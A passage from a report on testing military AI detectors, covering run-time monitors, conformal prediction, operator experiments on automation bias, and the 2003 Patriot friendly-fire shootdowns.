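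Model cards are more useful to the people who write operating limits than to the operators who follow them. The drone's card could contain the full table of haze and angle results, including the weak result for views from above. In the manual, this would become an instruction, and the screen would show a warning when the camera tilted too far. Each step removes detail, so each version needs a reference to the one before it. Otherwise a warning may remain in use after the test result behind it is no longer valid.

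The case for a lockout is strongest when the system can reliably measure the condition that triggers it and the crew has another way to do the job. The system can easily get a reliable measurement of a camera's tilt, but perhaps not of visibility along the camera's line of sight. A lockout also needs separate thresholds for switching the detector off and on, for instance off when visibility falls below 5 km and on again when it rises above 6 km. Otherwise the boxes may flicker on and off when visibility is near the limit.

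Switching off a machine that acts by itself may be dangerous. A ground vehicle can often stop where it is, but an aircraft needs something else to fly it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes responses that range from an alert to a recovery manoeuvre or a safe shutdown.

### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is software that checks during use whether the system is still inside its operating envelope. It can enforce a limit that a person could also check, such as camera tilt, or respond to measurements that a person could not make by looking at the picture.

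The US guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes run-time assurance, which pairs a learned model with a less capable but more dependable alternative that may be a simpler program or a person. A decision module chooses between them for each input. It can check whether the system is in a state that was rare in training, whether the input or output is outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change to the input would change the output.

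According to the Department of Defense, testers also have to verify that the monitor recognises trouble in real time, that the switch works in both directions, and that the alternative can perform the mission in the cases it receives. If a person takes over, testers have to examine fatigue, attention and response time as well. Problems with attention and response time are easy to underestimate, because the person receives the hardest pictures, often after having had little to do.

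*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of monitor on a detector that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The first applied rules to the aircraft's position and attitude, such as a maximum roll of ten degrees. The second used out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. It measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges, and rejected the image if any measurement was extreme compared with the training set. The third examined the detector's internal values and rejected a result if these values did not resemble the ones behind earlier correct detections.

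The monitors were tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not seen in training. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported figures.

| Monitor | Images with errors that got through | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position rules | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image measurements | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
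| Detector's internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The first two columns are shares of all images. Together the monitors nearly halved the errors that got through, but largely by rejecting 41 per cent of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would have left errors in about 12 per cent of all images, against 10.5 per cent with the monitors. A pilot could therefore be only slightly more confident in an accepted result than in a result without the monitors. The monitor that used internal values achieved most of that improvement while rejecting far fewer images.

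The results were different in fog. In the densest simulated fog, the detector made errors on 29 per cent of images, and the image-measurement monitor caught nearly all of these errors. But it also rejected most of the 71 per cent of images that the detector had handled correctly. In total it rejected about 95 per cent of images, which made the detector practically unusable. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for rare conditions. That may be reasonable for an airliner that can divert, but a drone crew on a foggy coast would have no detector for days.

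The same monitor rejected 19 per cent of images with a medium level of blur like that of frosted glass. This was the same share as in the ordinary test, although the detector's errors had almost doubled to 39 per cent. The measurements the monitor used had changed little. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

### Reading detection and false-alarm rates

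Published false-positive rates for out-of-distribution detection are easy to misread because researchers define "positive" differently. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) treats degraded images as positive, so a false positive is a false alarm on a good image. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) treats familiar objects as positive, so a false positive is an unfamiliar object that the monitor failed to flag. A buyer who compares two products by their false-positive rates could be comparing false alarms, which are a nuisance, with missed detections, which are dangerous.

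The rates also depend heavily on the test images. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a set of test images drawn from a well-known collection, the lowest false-positive rate among 21 methods was 64.4 per cent at a true-positive rate of 95 per cent. One model that averaged 21 per cent on other test sets had a false-positive rate of at least 65 per cent on this one. The average false-positive rate on 11 other sets fell from 22.6 to 12.2 per cent when the researchers used samples cleaned of errors.

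A monitor can miss objects that look obviously odd to a person, so an operator cannot assume that it will catch them. *ICONIC-444* (2026) reports that one method had a false-positive rate of 91 per cent for wood pellets and 58 per cent for cigarette butts, though people could easily tell both from the familiar objects.

*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) examined software that looks for unusual events in surveillance footage. When set to catch 90 per cent of abnormal frames, the software produced a median of about 31,900 false alarms an hour. An hour of video at ten frames a second contains 36,000 frames. On footage from a new source, the median rose to about 32,500, roughly what flagging nine frames in ten at random would produce. The software could merge neighbouring alarms to spare an operator thousands of separate messages, but merging would not help it distinguish normal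 frames from abnormal ones.

### Abstention and missed objects

The simplest monitor uses the confidence score the model already produces. When the score falls below a chosen threshold, the software abstains by hiding the label or showing "unknown". Abstention is only as reliable as the scores. In the earlier calibration example, if the software showed only high-scoring labels, 5 per cent of them would be wrong in clear air and 30 per cent in haze. To keep errors at 5 per cent in haze, developers would need a different threshold, and the software would need to detect when to apply it.

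A threshold on label scores also cannot catch vehicles the detector misses, because they have no score. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, studied this problem in a detector that finds road users with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They tried using the highest score in each frame as a warning sign, expecting it to be low when objects were missed, but it did worse than chance. This is probably because crowded frames contain more objects to miss and more chances for one high score.

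Yatbaz and colleagues built their own monitor, which follows the detector's internal values over several frames. When set to catch half of the frames in which the detector missed an object, it raised false alarms on 24 per cent of the other frames. The false-alarm rate rose to 64 per cent when the monitor was set to catch 90 per cent of the misses, and to 76 per cent when it was set to catch 95 per cent. About 15 per cent of frames in the test contained a miss, so at the 90 per cent setting the alarm would sound on about two frames in three, and four out of five alarms would be false. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a supervisory signal that needs little computation, not as a safety guarantee.

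Monitors do better when developers train them on the detector's own mistakes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor that compares a person detector's internal values with those of a general-purpose vision model and rejects images on which the two disagree. They set its threshold to reject about 5 per cent of the images the detector had handled correctly. Among the accepted images, the share of people found rose from 64.3 to 84.5 per cent. Three standard out-of-distribution methods, which look for unusual images, raised it to no more than 65.5 per cent, because the detector often failed on ordinary ones.

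In rain, snow and fog, when a military user might well need the monitor most, the gain was much smaller, from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. The figures also exclude everyone in the rejected images, which may show the most crowded or confusing scenes. Someone still has to search those images. Zimmermann and colleagues add that running a second vision model takes significant computing time, which a small drone may not have.

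### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one, and guarantees that the set will contain the right label at a chosen rate. Suppose developers have 99 labelled images that they did not use for training. For each image, they calculate one minus the score the model gave the right label, so a large number means the model did badly. They sort the 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest, say 0.7. For each new image, the software lists every label with a score of at least 0.3 (one minus 0.7).

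If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99, its number is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions when ranked with theirs. In 90 of those positions it is no larger than the cut-off, so the set contains the right label at least 90 per cent of the time. In general, with n images and a permitted error rate α, developers set the cut-off at the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

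An operator can use the number of labels in the set to judge how ambiguous an object is. A set that contains only "tracked vehicle" gives one answer, while "tracked vehicle, lorry, rock" is a reason to ask for the second sensor. The method doesn't require the model's scores to be well calibrated or its behaviour to be smooth. If it is applied only to the labels of boxes the detector has drawn, it does not help with vehicles the detector missed.

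The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration and field images were equally likely to arrive in any order. Images from a clear test range and a hazy coast are not exchangeable. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) includes results for increasingly severe fog. One method's sets contained the right label about 80 per cent of the time at first but only about 40 per cent in the worst fog, while another method's stayed near 90 per cent.

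Methods that allow for a shift in the data usually produce larger sets of possible labels. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that standard conformal prediction failed on corrupted images, while adjusted versions gave usable sets when the corruption was mild or moderate. Developers have to choose in advance how large a shift to allow for. The guarantee can fail if the actual shift is larger, but allowing for too large a shift may give the operator so many labels that the set is no help.

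The guarantee can also fail when the mix of objects changes, even if each object looks the same as before. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that the sets will contain the right label less often than they should when hard cases are more common in the field than in the calibration data. Even when the sets meet the overall rate, they could omit the right label every time for a rare class such as tanks.

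*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends collecting new calibration images for each setting. A unit could do this soon after it arrives in a theatre, if someone can establish what the objects in the images really are. But with as few as 99 images and a target of 90 per cent, the true long-run rate for a particular cut-off could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 95 per cent. The unit would also need to replace the images when the season or the enemy's equipment changed.

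### Narrow and wide limits

A narrow limit protects users from untested conditions, but it can make a system nearly useless. On the hypothetical coast where six scenes in ten are hazy, a 5 km limit might bar crews from relying on the drone's detector for most of a deployment. Crews may then leave the system behind or ignore the card. If they learn to ignore a warning about mild haze, they may also ignore one about conditions in which the detector finds almost nothing. Experiments with operators are needed to find out how people respond to repeated warnings.

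Whether a strict limit is safer depends on what replaces the system. In the invented trial, the detector found 83 per cent of vehicles at 3 km. If a crew searching by eye would find only 60 per cent, switching the detector off would make the search worse, even though the trial had not shown that the detector met the requirement. Together, the crew and detector would find about 93 per cent if they missed vehicles independently. Under the card's rules, crews therefore keep the detector's boxes on the screen but do not treat an area without boxes as searched.

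Some wide limits go further beyond the evidence than others. Letting users rely on the detector at 3 km would mean accepting a true rate in the simulation that might be a few points below the requirement. Letting them rely on it at night would mean accepting a rate that could be anything, because nobody has tested it then. A programme office under pressure to widen a limit does less harm by moving a tested boundary slightly than by allowing use in an untested condition.

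A force can set different limits for different jobs. A system that misses one vehicle in five may be acceptable when analysts are estimating traffic on a road over a month, but not when a convoy is about to use that road. A single limit would be too strict for the analysts or too loose for the convoy. Separate limits make the manual longer, and crews have to know which job they are doing.

The Department of Defense suggests a gradual approach called task-based certification. An autonomous system, like a trainee, is first approved for a few tasks in limited conditions, then for more as evidence accumulates. The approach needs realistic scenarios and clear measures of success, which take time and money to develop. It also assumes that the system will keep improving, so a force needs to be willing to keep the existing limits if there isn't enough evidence to relax them.

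A limit can prevent testers from collecting evidence about performance outside it. If crews switch the detector off whenever visibility drops below 5 km, testers will never learn how it performs at 4 km in the theatre. The force could keep the detector running but hide its boxes from the crew, record the results, and have analysts check them later against radar and human searches. Testers would then have field data from outside the limit before anyone had to rely on the detector in those conditions.

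## What experiments with operators have found

Under the card in the drone example, crews should treat an area without boxes as unsearched when visibility falls below 5 km. A crew that has memorized the card may still see no boxes in haze and fly on. Only experiments with people can show how often this happens, and whether telling users about a system's weaknesses changes what they do. Researchers have run few such experiments on military tasks, and most participants have been students or members of the general public.

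### A warning about a ten-second delay

The Canadian defence research agency's study *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) tested two aids meant to stop infantry from shooting their own side. An identify-friend-or-foe device sits on the rifle and shows a blue light when the soldier aims at someone who carries a working friendly transponder. A blue-force tracker is a hand-held map on which blue dots mark friendly soldiers.

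Participants played an infantryman at a fixed post in a computer simulation. Figures crossed their view one at a time, and the participants had to shoot enemies and spare friends. In the first experiment, 24 people did this without an aid, with the rifle device, and with the tracker. Both aids increased the share of enemies shot and reduced the share of friends shot, by about the same amount.

In the second experiment, the researchers tested a delayed tracker on another 24 people and discarded one person's data. The map was up to date in the first block of trials. In the second, the dots lagged ten seconds behind the figures, and nobody told the participants. In the third, the lag remained but the researchers warned participants about it, and in the last the map was up to date again. Participants shot more than 90 per cent of enemies throughout. They shot far more friends when the map lagged,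 and the warning made no measurable difference.

A figure walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 15 metres in ten seconds. A participant who saw a figure with no dot beside it could easily take the figure for an enemy. To use the warning, the participant had to work out where the owner of each nearby dot had gone since the last update, while deciding whether to shoot. The warning was accurate but did not tell participants what to do. An instruction such as "Hold fire if there is a dot within 20 metres" might have worked better, but Bryant and Smith did not test one.

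The order of the blocks makes the result harder to interpret. Everyone experienced the unannounced lag first, so some participants may have noticed it themselves and learned nothing new from the later warning. Warning half the participants from the start would be a fairer test. Still, by the third block people had both the warning and more practice, and they did no better.

### Better judgement or more caution

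If a warning does reduce the number of friends shot, users may have become better at telling friends from enemies, or they may just be shooting less. Signal detection theory separates the two effects. It starts from the hit rate H, here the share of enemies shot, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of friends shot. A function called z converts each proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Then:

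d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias = ½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, pronounced "d-prime", measures discrimination and is zero for someone who cannot tell friend from enemy at all. A positive bias means a tendency to shoot whoever appears. Textbooks usually put a minus sign in front of the bias formula. Bryant and Smith do too, but they report positive values for a tendency to shoot, which fits the version above, without the minus sign.

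These hypothetical users show the difference:

| | Enemies shot | Friends shot | d′ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a warning | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| After, if only more cautious | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| After, if better at telling them apart | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

Half as many friends are shot in both cases. The merely cautious user also lets twice as many enemies go, and an evaluator who counted only friendly-fire incidents would miss this.

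In the Canadian experiment, bias moved sharply towards shooting when the map lagged, with or without the warning. Bryant and Smith conclude that discrimination stayed essentially the same, which is too strong. If someone keeps shooting 95 per cent of enemies while the share of friends shot rises from 5 to 25 per cent, d′, the measure of discrimination, falls from 3.29 to 2.32. Their published variance implies a standard error of about 0.4 for the difference in d′ between two blocks, so an experiment on 23 people could easily miss a real drop of 0.5.

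For a system that gives advice, testers need two other rates: the share of the machine's errors that users catch (k), and the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overrule (r). Appropriate reliance means a high k and a low r. In a choice between two answers, a machine with accuracy a and its user are right together this often:

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)k

Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, a summary of a conference session in Seoul, that a system with 95 per cent accuracy may be less reliable in use than one with 90 per cent if its users struggle to correct its mistakes. Suppose users overrule 2 per cent of correct outputs from either system. Users who catch only 20 per cent of the more accurate system's errors would end up with the right answer 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 95.2 per cent for users who catch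 70 per cent of the less accurate system's errors.

The formula also shows that a warning that makes users suspicious of everything can make the team less accurate, even though users catch more mistakes. If a model is 95 per cent accurate, overruling one more in every hundred correct outputs lowers the team's accuracy as much as catching 19 more in every hundred errors raises it. A commander might still accept the lower accuracy, because a needless second look usually does less harm than a strike on the wrong vehicle.

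### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

An operator told only that an aid is "90 per cent accurate" does not know which of its answers to doubt. In an invented example, an operator who would be right 80 per cent of the time without the aid judges 600 pictures, 500 taken in clear air and 100 in haze.

| What the operator knows | What the operator does | Right in clear air | Right in haze | Overall |
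|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the aid | Ignores it | 400 | 80 | 80% |
| It is right 90% of the time | Always follows it | 490 | 50 | 90% |
| It is right 90% of the time | Follows it nine times in ten, at random | 481 | 53 | 89% |
| It is right 98% of the time in clear air and 50% in haze | Follows it only in clear air | 490 | 80 | 95% |

An operator who knows where the aid fails makes half as many errors. The operator in the third row tries to match reliance on the aid to its reliability, but does slightly worse than one who always follows it, because the operator doubts the aid on the wrong pictures.

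The benefit depends on failures clustering in conditions that people can recognise. Clustering, at least, seems common. *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (Fan, Oh and colleagues, 2008) bases its experiment with 60 command-and-control teams on the observation that many failures of real automation are systematic. The operator also needs an alternative that works where the aid does not. An operator who, like the aid, does no better than chance in haze gains nothing by taking over, though knowing that the aid fails there may still be a reason to call for radar.

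A single reliability figure can also hide differences between a device's responses. A blue light on the Canadian rifle device is strong evidence of a friend. No light can mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed, and which is most likely depends on how common each is, as with the drone's detections. Suppose that 90 of 100 people are friends, the other ten are enemies, and one transponder in ten fails. The light stays off for all ten enemies and for nine friends, so a person who gets no light is only slightly more likely to be an enemy than a friend. A soldier who knows only that transponders work nine times in ten could easily take the lack of a light as strong evidence of an enemy.

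Developers can also show users how reliable a system is in each case. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter tested this with pilots using a neural-network aid for detecting and handling in-flight icing. Pilots' trust matched the aid's actual performance more closely when a display showed the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time than when they were told only its overall reliability.

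This is the most encouraging result for designers, but it depends on the displayed confidence being accurate. In the earlier haze example, a live display of the overconfident scores would have reassured the crew when it had reason to doubt the system.

People seem to respond to displayed confidence. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people a target-detection task with advice from an imperfect aid. The researchers presented the aid as an expert or a novice, and its confidence as 75, 50 or 25 per cent. Participants were more willing to comply when the aid was presented as a highly confident expert. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the labels are.

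### What people do when told a system was tested

Crews may hear only that a system has passed its tests. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured how people respond to that kind of assurance by surveying about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, all partly hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each.

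After most answers, an adviser recommended "friend" or "enemy", and participants could switch their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, and whether it was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. Participants switched 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an algorithm, describing it as extensively tested and trained raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points, after adjusting for other factors. Harder pictures raised it by 3.5 points.

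People who already trusted AI switched more readily when they read that the algorithm had been through extensive testing. The description made little difference to people whose general trust in AI was below the median. Test results may therefore be least persuasive to the users most likely to leave a good system switched off.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were predicted to switch to an algorithm's advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for those with a little more and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see the peak as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information contradicts it. They compare it to the overconfidence of beginners.

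The evidence for that curve is weakest at its right-hand end, because three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that could reach 1, and only 25 people answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. Switching is also a poor measure of bias, because a person who changes a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. A more useful measure is the share of consequential switches that corrected an error rather than introduced one. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased.

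Many participants could barely do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, and guessing would give 2.5 on average. Someone who is guessing can reasonably take advice from an adviser that has passed extensive tests, and it is hard to call that bias.

Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether each recommendation would be right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The experiment therefore measures how far people act on a claim about testing, but it cannot show whether a true claim would have improved their decisions.

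### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They counted it as automation bias when someone switched to an algorithm's wrong answer, and as algorithm aversion when someone rejected an algorithm's right answer. Both measures covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

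Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. Aversion rates were almost identical, at 44.4 and 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias, and that both groups are much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

The published totals cast doubt on the second conclusion. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an algorithm, so the design would produce about 524 easier rounds with an algorithm's advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). The reported total is 516. For the public, the expected total is 1,560 and the reported total is 1,592. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the reported totals appear to include all the rounds with an algorithm's advice.

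If so, a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after the algorithm agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. The aversion figures may consist mostly of people who had no reason to change their answers. The comparison of automation bias still holds, but the percentages are too low because the algorithm gave wrong advice in only about half the rounds. A statistical model restricted to those rounds gives better estimates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to and knowledge of AI.

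Cadets also responded more than the public to the claim about testing. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the public's rates were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. It made little difference to cadets whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets pay attention to justified confidence. That is encouraging if the people who write such descriptions are careful, but the cadets had only one sentence as evidence, and a false sentence would presumably have had the same effect.

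It is less clear why cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may have helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. There is little support for the AI part of this explanation in their model, where AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. Cadets were also much better at the task from the start, answering 77 per cent correctly during practice against 52 per cent for the public, and the model may not fully adjust for that advantage. The surveys were three years apart, the public came from nine countries, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey.

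Cadets were also more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, while in the public sample those who agreed led by 26.6 points. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which found that some military respondents trust AI in principle but take a conservative view of its proper use and oversight. Survey answers like these can help a force decide what to explain to its officers, but they don't show what an officer will do when using an AI system.

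### Explanations and practice with failures

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help users spot wrong answers, as designers often hope. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to think critically and check the output against other information. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For the drone, a second camera view may be more useful than a sentence about why the software chose "tracked vehicle", because the operator can use the view to check that answer independently.

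Operators find it harder to keep checking a system that performs well. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A crew that watches a 95 per cent accurate detector label 20 objects has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no errors. Trainers who want crews to recognise failures have to collect examples from test records and show them to the crews.

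Neither of the aircraft surveys tested this kind of training. In their practice rounds, participants received feedback on their own performance, before any adviser appeared. A proper trial would randomly assign half the crews to study known failures of the drone's detector, such as vehicles seen from above in haze, and the other half to spend the same time on ordinary pictures. Both groups would then judge new pictures, some with errors and some without.

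If the training works, crews should catch more errors without overruling more correct labels. If they also overrule more correct labels, the training may have taught them little more than general suspicion. The trial would need several kinds of failure, including some the crews had not studied, because people who have learned to watch for steep angles may relax when the camera is level. It would also need repeating after a major software update, because crews who have learned version 4's weaknesses could look in the wrong places when they use version 5.

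### From volunteers to trained crews

Experiments with military scenarios often use civilians because students are easier to recruit than soldiers. For example, in *Unreliable Information in Infantry Situation Awareness*, Chancey and Bliss (2012) sent 36 students through a simulated combat zone with information that was 100, 75 or 50 per cent reliable. Such work can show whether an effect exists, but the size of the effect may be quite different in people who have trained for years and expect to answer for their mistakes.

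Experiments with small groups can use live fire. For *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, Kogler (2003) had 12 military police soldiers shoot at friendly and enemy targets through goggles that let in different amounts of light. Their rifles carried an identification aid that was 100 or 60 per cent reliable. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability made a statistically significant difference. The test was far closer to combat than a web survey, but 12 people cannot represent the range of skill and temperament in an army.

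*Leading the Convoy* describes a comparison of 126 undergraduates with 29 members of special operations forces. Everyone chose a convoy route after receiving conflicting advice from a person and a machine. The comparison does not settle how far student results carry over to soldiers, because the students averaged 19 years old and the special operations members 38, so any difference between the groups could come from age as well as military experience. Researchers could separate these effects by adding civilians in their late thirties.

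The aircraft surveys set a seven-second time limit, but participants were at home and not in an emergency. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, pilots gave feedback on two early designs for software to help them divert a flight. They seemed to prefer a design that pointed out relevant facts to one that ranked their options. They refused to work out how far to trust the software in the middle of an emergency, and wanted a guarantee that it was trustworthy. No test can give that guarantee for a learned model, but the pilots' objection supports setting operating limits before the mission, so that the crew only has to recognise a condition and carry out an agreed action.

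The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, whereas a crew may use a detector for months. An operator who has seen 200 correct labels in a row in clear air has good evidence that the detector is at least 98.5 per cent reliable in those conditions. Those labels are not evidence of how it performs in haze, but they may make the operator less likely to remember a warning about haze. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that users have to keep readjusting their trust as a system's performance changes, but a single session can't show whether they do.

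The experiments also left out most of the organisation around an operator. Participants decided alone, with no commander waiting for an answer and no enemy trying to exploit their habits. Horowitz and Kahn note that in the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, established practice favoured the automatic settings. A crew that follows such a practice may make the same mistake as a biased individual, even if no one in the crew has that bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly treats safe use as depending on both the system and the people responsible for operating it.

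Perhaps the most serious gap for the drone crew is the type of error studied. Both aircraft surveys measured errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice. The 5 km limit is meant to prevent errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gives no alert. The Canadian tracker came closer, since a missing dot could mislead a participant, but the resulting mistake was shooting rather than failing to act. None of these results shows how many crews would follow a card's instruction to search an empty-looking area by eye.

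### Thousands of test cases and dozens of people

Tests of a model can include far more trials than tests of its users. Helmer and colleagues write that evaluations of AI typically rely on massive numbers of tests, while most systems might at best get "tens of test participants". Covering the 243 combinations of conditions in the earlier example took 7,047 trials. At two minutes each, one crew would need about 235 hours, or nearly six working weeks, and by the end would be tired and no longer typical of users.

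Model errors are even scarcer. If 30 operators each judge 40 outputs from a model that is 95 per cent accurate, only about 60 of their 1,200 decisions involve an error. If they catch half of these, the estimated catch rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The real margin is wider, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If all 30 operators see the same 40 outputs, the test covers only two different errors.

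Testers can narrow the margin of error by adding more failures to the set. When half the outputs are wrong, 1,200 decisions include 600 errors and the margin shrinks to about four percentage points. But users who notice so many errors will probably become more watchful than they would be with the real system. The findings on consistently accurate aids suggest that such a test would overstate the share of errors crews catch in service.

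A compromise is to run the model alone on thousands of pictures, sort the results by condition, and give users a smaller sample from each condition. Testers can then reweight the users' results to match conditions in the theatre, as they would the model's. The sample should be mostly correct outputs, with the failures spread thinly over several sessions. This takes longer, and testers must still assume that users will behave in the theatre as they did in the test.

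Simulated users cannot yet fill the gap because nobody has a validated way to model them, according to Helmer and colleagues. Michael Boardman of Britain's defence laboratory, who spoke in Seoul, said that testing may have to be repeated when the setting changes, possibly quickly and in theatre. During exercises, a unit could occasionally insert recorded failures into the drone's video and log whether crews caught them. That would give testers a few more errors each week, from the people who will use the system.

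## What incident investigations have shown

Accident investigations examine how trained people used a fielded system in war, under pressures that experiments with volunteers leave out. Two American cases involved weaknesses that somebody in the organisation had already noticed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft. On 28 February 2026, a US missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab.

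### What the Army knew about Patriot

Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks an object, and its computer classifies the object by comparing its speed, height and path with stored criteria. Programmers wrote those criteria, and Patriot did not use machine learning.

Crews could run the system in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to order each launch. In automatic mode, the computer fires at any track that meets the criteria unless someone stops it. Automatic mode exists because a ballistic missile may arrive too fast for a crew to discuss it.

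The Army had known for years that the computer could misclassify the objects it tracked. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the problem had appeared in operational tests in the 1980s and that neither software changes nor crew training had dealt with it properly. The public summary of the Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) describes a similar history with identify-friend-or-foe equipment, which sends a coded radio signal and checks for a coded reply. The equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board, which advises the Pentagon, was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix.

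Little of this reached the crews in a usable form. The British inquiry found that the crew was fully trained (summarised in Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats and gave them little practice with the specific threat from Iraq or with false alarms.

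### Two aircraft in eleven days

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight for them. They sent a coded identification query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

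The inquiry found that the false symbol appeared because the rule was too broad. Programmers had based its criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met those criteria. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq actually had. It also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited to fire, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change.

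The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States that night, so the crew had to relay messages through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. The crew had not loaded the codes for one of two identification modes. Investigators also found no evidence that the Tornado's transponder had responded to any identification signal during the flight, and thought a power failure was the most likely reason.

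The crew knew what the symbol meant but not how easily a friendly aircraft could trigger it. An operating limit might have required them to treat the symbol as doubtful when it appeared near an approach path to a friendly base, and to check with headquarters before firing. But waiting could be fatal if the missile were real. Nobody had asked the crew to consider this choice beforehand, and a minute at night was too little time to work it out.

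On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the sequence in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, batteries had begun keeping their launchers on standby to prevent accidental firing. When a false ballistic-missile track appeared, a commander ordered the battery to make its launchers ready but did not order it to fire. The battery's computer was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The new precaution depended on everyone remembering how it would interact with automatic mode.

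Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft. Nobody was hurt.

### A rare fault and a crowded sky

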